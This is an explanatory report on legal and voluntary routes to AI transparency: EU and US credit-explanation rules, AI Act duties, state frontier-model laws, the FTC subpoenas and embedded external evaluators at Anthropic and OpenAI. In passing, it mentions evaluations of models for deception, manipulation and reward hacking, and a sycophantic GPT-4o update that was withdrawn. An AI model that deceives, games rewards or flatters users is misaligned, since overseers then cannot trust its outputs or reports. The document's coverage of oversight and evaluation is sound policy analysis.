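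*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its February 2025 judgment, says that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to say how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. By that standard, a bank that published all its model's weights would still have to give its customer an explanation. A detailed account of every step would be inadequate for the same reason.

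Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court did not order the company to publish it, but ruled that a company that wants to protect information must give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person made the final decision. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only to certain "high-risk" uses, which include judging creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. It would not help the customer who got a wrong answer about a bank fee, because that answer is not a decision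 about anyone.

It is doubtful whether Article 86 helps anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that the right applies to no systems until December 2027.

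Opinions also differ on how much the right will add. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) campaigned for it and insists that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, the right's practical impact is likely to be limited because it sits "in the shadow" of the GDPR and covers few kinds of system. Article 86 itself applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

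American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Telling an applicant that she missed the minimum score is not enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. An American applicant may therefore learn less than the EU court's ruling suggests applicants should.

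In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions. If a model is too opaque to yield those reasons, the lender may not use it for such decisions. A new administration can withdraw this guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself. The rule places the burden of opacity on the lender rather than the applicant, but it does not establish that the lender's reasons were good.

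The school district in Houston, Texas, used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with the results the software had predicted. The district used these ratings in deciding whom to dismiss, but SAS kept its equations and code secret. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores before losing their jobs. The district had acknowledged that it could not simply correct one teacher's score, since a new calculation might change everyone else's.

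The judge reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district might have to stop using secret scores for such decisions. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

Secrecy was the main obstacle in Houston, but publication would achieve less if a language model rated the teachers. A teacher with the weights, the prompt and her own file could rerun the calculation and discover, for example, that someone had entered the wrong class. She still could not tell from the weights whether the model rated teaching fairly.

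### Can a language model give such reasons?

Both the EU court and Regulation B require an explanation of how the decision was actually made, so a lender that simply passes on the explanation the model generates for a refusal risks giving a false reason.

The court's suggestion about different data is more promising, because a lender can follow it without examining the model's weights. Suppose a lender refuses an application when its model gives "refuse" a probability above 0.5. For an applicant with two late payments and a monthly income of €1,900, the probability is 0.70. If the lender raises the income to €2,300 and reruns the model, the probability falls to 0.40. If the lender removes the late payments instead, it falls only to 0.66. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that an income of €2,300 would have been enough, but that a clean payment record alone would not have been.

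This is a real explanation, but it covers only the changes that the lender tried. An application with 20 facts, each present or absent, has more than a million possible versions. The lender may not think to change the applicant's name or the wording of her covering letter, though either might have mattered. To run the tests, the lender also needs the exact application, the prompt and the version of the model it used that day. If it kept none of these, the applicant's right to an explanation can't recover them.

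A lender could avoid most of the difficulty by using the model only to copy the applicant's income and payment history from her documents, then deciding by a fixed table of points. The lender could give exact reasons for its decision, and the applicant could check whether the model had copied her figures correctly. The lender would lose any other information the model might have extracted from the file, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff in a field where the law requires reasons.

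### How the model was made

Someone who is given the reasons for one decision still doesn't learn what the model was trained on or what its developer knew about its faults. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has imposed separate duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. These companies must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. They must also tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

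Only the last of these gives the public a document to read. The Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the broad types of licensed and user data, and whether the developer used machine-generated text. For text collected from the web, a large company must list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. A writer could find out whether the developer drew heavily on a site that hosts her work, but not whether it used one particular book, and a small personal website would probably not be on the list.

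The summary makes a model's sources less secret, but it cannot show which of them influenced a particular answer. Even developers who have all the data find that very hard to work out. A duty to publish also cannot recover lost records. For models released before August 2025, the Commission's guidance lets a company state and justify gaps where it can no longer find the information.

Providers of these older models also have more time to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists their deadline as 2 August 2027, which the Omnibus did not change. This group includes GPT-4o, a 2024 model whose sycophantic update OpenAI had to withdraw. The duties already apply to newer models, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

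The Commission's AI Office enforces them. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the office may demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw the model. The office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. Fines for breaking the general-purpose rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate a model matters most here because it lets the office run a test that the company never ran, though the public benefits only if the office publishes what it finds.

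Before these duties took effect, outsiders could only count what companies chose to reveal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, does this with 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as data, computation, testing and use. Its December 2025 edition gave these scores.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
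| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of that drop may be due to changes in the indicators and in the list of companies, so it may overstate how much more secretive companies have become. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM and xAI both sell language models to businesses, but IBM disclosed nearly seven times as many of the listed items, so most of the missing disclosures are due to choice rather than technical limits.

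A company can score high on the index without anyone understanding its models. IBM earned its points by answering questions about how it built and tested its models, not by explaining their weights. Companies get credit for disclosing a fact whether it is reassuring or alarming. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights and still did not score well.

### Proof of testing

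A customer of the bank's chatbot would learn more from sufficiently detailed test results than from a list of websites. Suppose the bank tried 1,000 realistic questions about fees and found two wrong answers. The true error rate would then probably be between about 0.02 and 0.7 percent, or roughly 5 to 144 wrong answers a month if the chatbot gives 20,000. If the bank said only that the chatbot "passed extensive testing", customers wouldn't know how many questions the bank tried, how many answers were wrong, how it chose the questions, or whether it has changed the model since.

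No American law requires the bank to publish such figures. The new state laws address much larger dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with the most computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of these risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

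New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million for each violation in California.

These laws mainly address secrecy. They also create records, because a company has to write down its method and keep to it. They do much less about missing tests, since each company largely decides which tests its framework includes and can comply easily by promising little. California lets companies black out trade secrets in the published version, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed, as far as they can without revealing the secrets.

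Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require this. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test or ignored its own procedure, which a reader of the published framework cannot. No audit has taken place yet, and the public benefit will depend on what auditors examine and how much of their findings is published.

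### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have started to give outside evaluators access before any law requires it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to examine this material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

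The arrangement's first results came within weeks, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check how METR interpreted it, which was the step that required the most judgment.

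In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider without access to private data would have had trouble making that criticism. The access therefore removes much of the secrecy between Anthropic and METR, but less of it between Anthropic and everyone else.

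OpenAI's programme, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November, has tighter limits. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce each examine an agreed subject. For Transluce this is the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in useful detail:

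- Its staff have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.
- OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if these meaningfully affected its conclusions.
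- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

The ban on discussing unreleased models is the most serious of these limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks could arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its release. Apollo was seeking this sort of access at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is still sound because testing a finished model cannot reveal what an earlier version did inside the company.

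Apollo's agreement places a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints, training data and records of interventions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the agreement's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain its limits "meta-transparency".

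Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers also think the programme falls far short of that promise.

A company can also refuse a voluntary evaluation. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. Inside evaluators can run tests that a company neglected and find records that it never published, but only if the company lets them in. Even then, they can't explain what most of the weights do any better than the company's own researchers can.

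### Questions under subpoena

A government agency can demand information without a company's consent. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

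The commission is using an old power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To show deception, it has to compare what a company told its customers with what the company did or knew, but it doesn't have to establish why a model misbehaved. If a developer advertised a safeguard that its own tests had shown to be weak, the advertisement and the test report would be the important evidence. This also gives published safety frameworks some force beyond the state laws, because the commission can compare a company's public promises with its conduct.

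A subpoena is a strong tool for obtaining secret records, but at first only the commission sees them, because it generally keeps them confidential during an investigation. The public may learn the contents through a lawsuit or a settlement, or never. As of early December, the commission had not published any findings. It can demand only records that exist, so a company that never ran a test has no results to hand over, although the absence of a test can be evidence.

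### When the government is the customer

Public bodies have more reason than private companies to insist on information before they adopt a language model, because people can usually switch banks but can't choose another tax office. As large customers, public bodies can demand this information through contracts. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which requires federal agencies to do so for large language models.

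The directive's political purpose was to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, but much of it is about documentation. Agencies must obtain from the supplier an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and limits (usually as a "model card"), guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the order's principles. They may also ask for more, such as test results and details of changes made after pretraining. The order tells agencies to avoid requiring suppliers to disclose weights, where practicable. Agencies would lose little by this, since few could learn much from the weights.

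The rule addresses secrecy between the supplier and the agency. It gives the public no right to see the documents or to have a decision explained. An earlier memorandum, M-25-21, does more for people affected by an agency's decisions. When an agency relies on AI for decisions with serious consequences, such as those about benefits, the memorandum requires testing before use, continued monitoring and, where appropriate, a chance for the person to have a human review the decision. Agencies can grant themselves waivers. Neither memorandum binds cities, so neither would have applied to New York's business chatbot.

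### Costs, secrets and paperwork

Companies object that all this is expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, which few developers could afford. The American state laws respond by exempting smaller companies from their main duties, but a small company's model can also do harm. The EU applies its basic duties more widely and reduces some requirements for small firms. Lack of preparation has also been an obstacle in the EU. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, attributes the 16-month delay to unfinished technical standards and a lack of bodies able to carry out assessments.

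Many of the cheaper measures would have helped in the cases known so far. Saving a chatbot's conversations and recording which model version produced them costs far less than an embedded team, and an investigation of a wrong fee could hardly begin without these records.

Another open question is who should pay for evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to embarrass that developer. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It is unclear whether charities could support such work on a large scale.

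The trade secret objection is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Details of a training method could help a competitor, and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. But a competitor would probably gain much less from learning how often a bank's chatbot misstates the bank's fees. When a secret is genuine, the EU court's approach of showing it to a judge or regulator seems better than letting the company decide alone, though it requires someone outside the company who can understand the information.

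Critics of disclosure rules also worry that companies will produce documents that satisfy the rules and inform nobody. Even a long document can have this problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR found that the published version did not adequately support that conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. The report would still have passed a check of whether the company had published one. METR found the weakness because the report set out an argument and evidence that a critic could compare with the conclusion.
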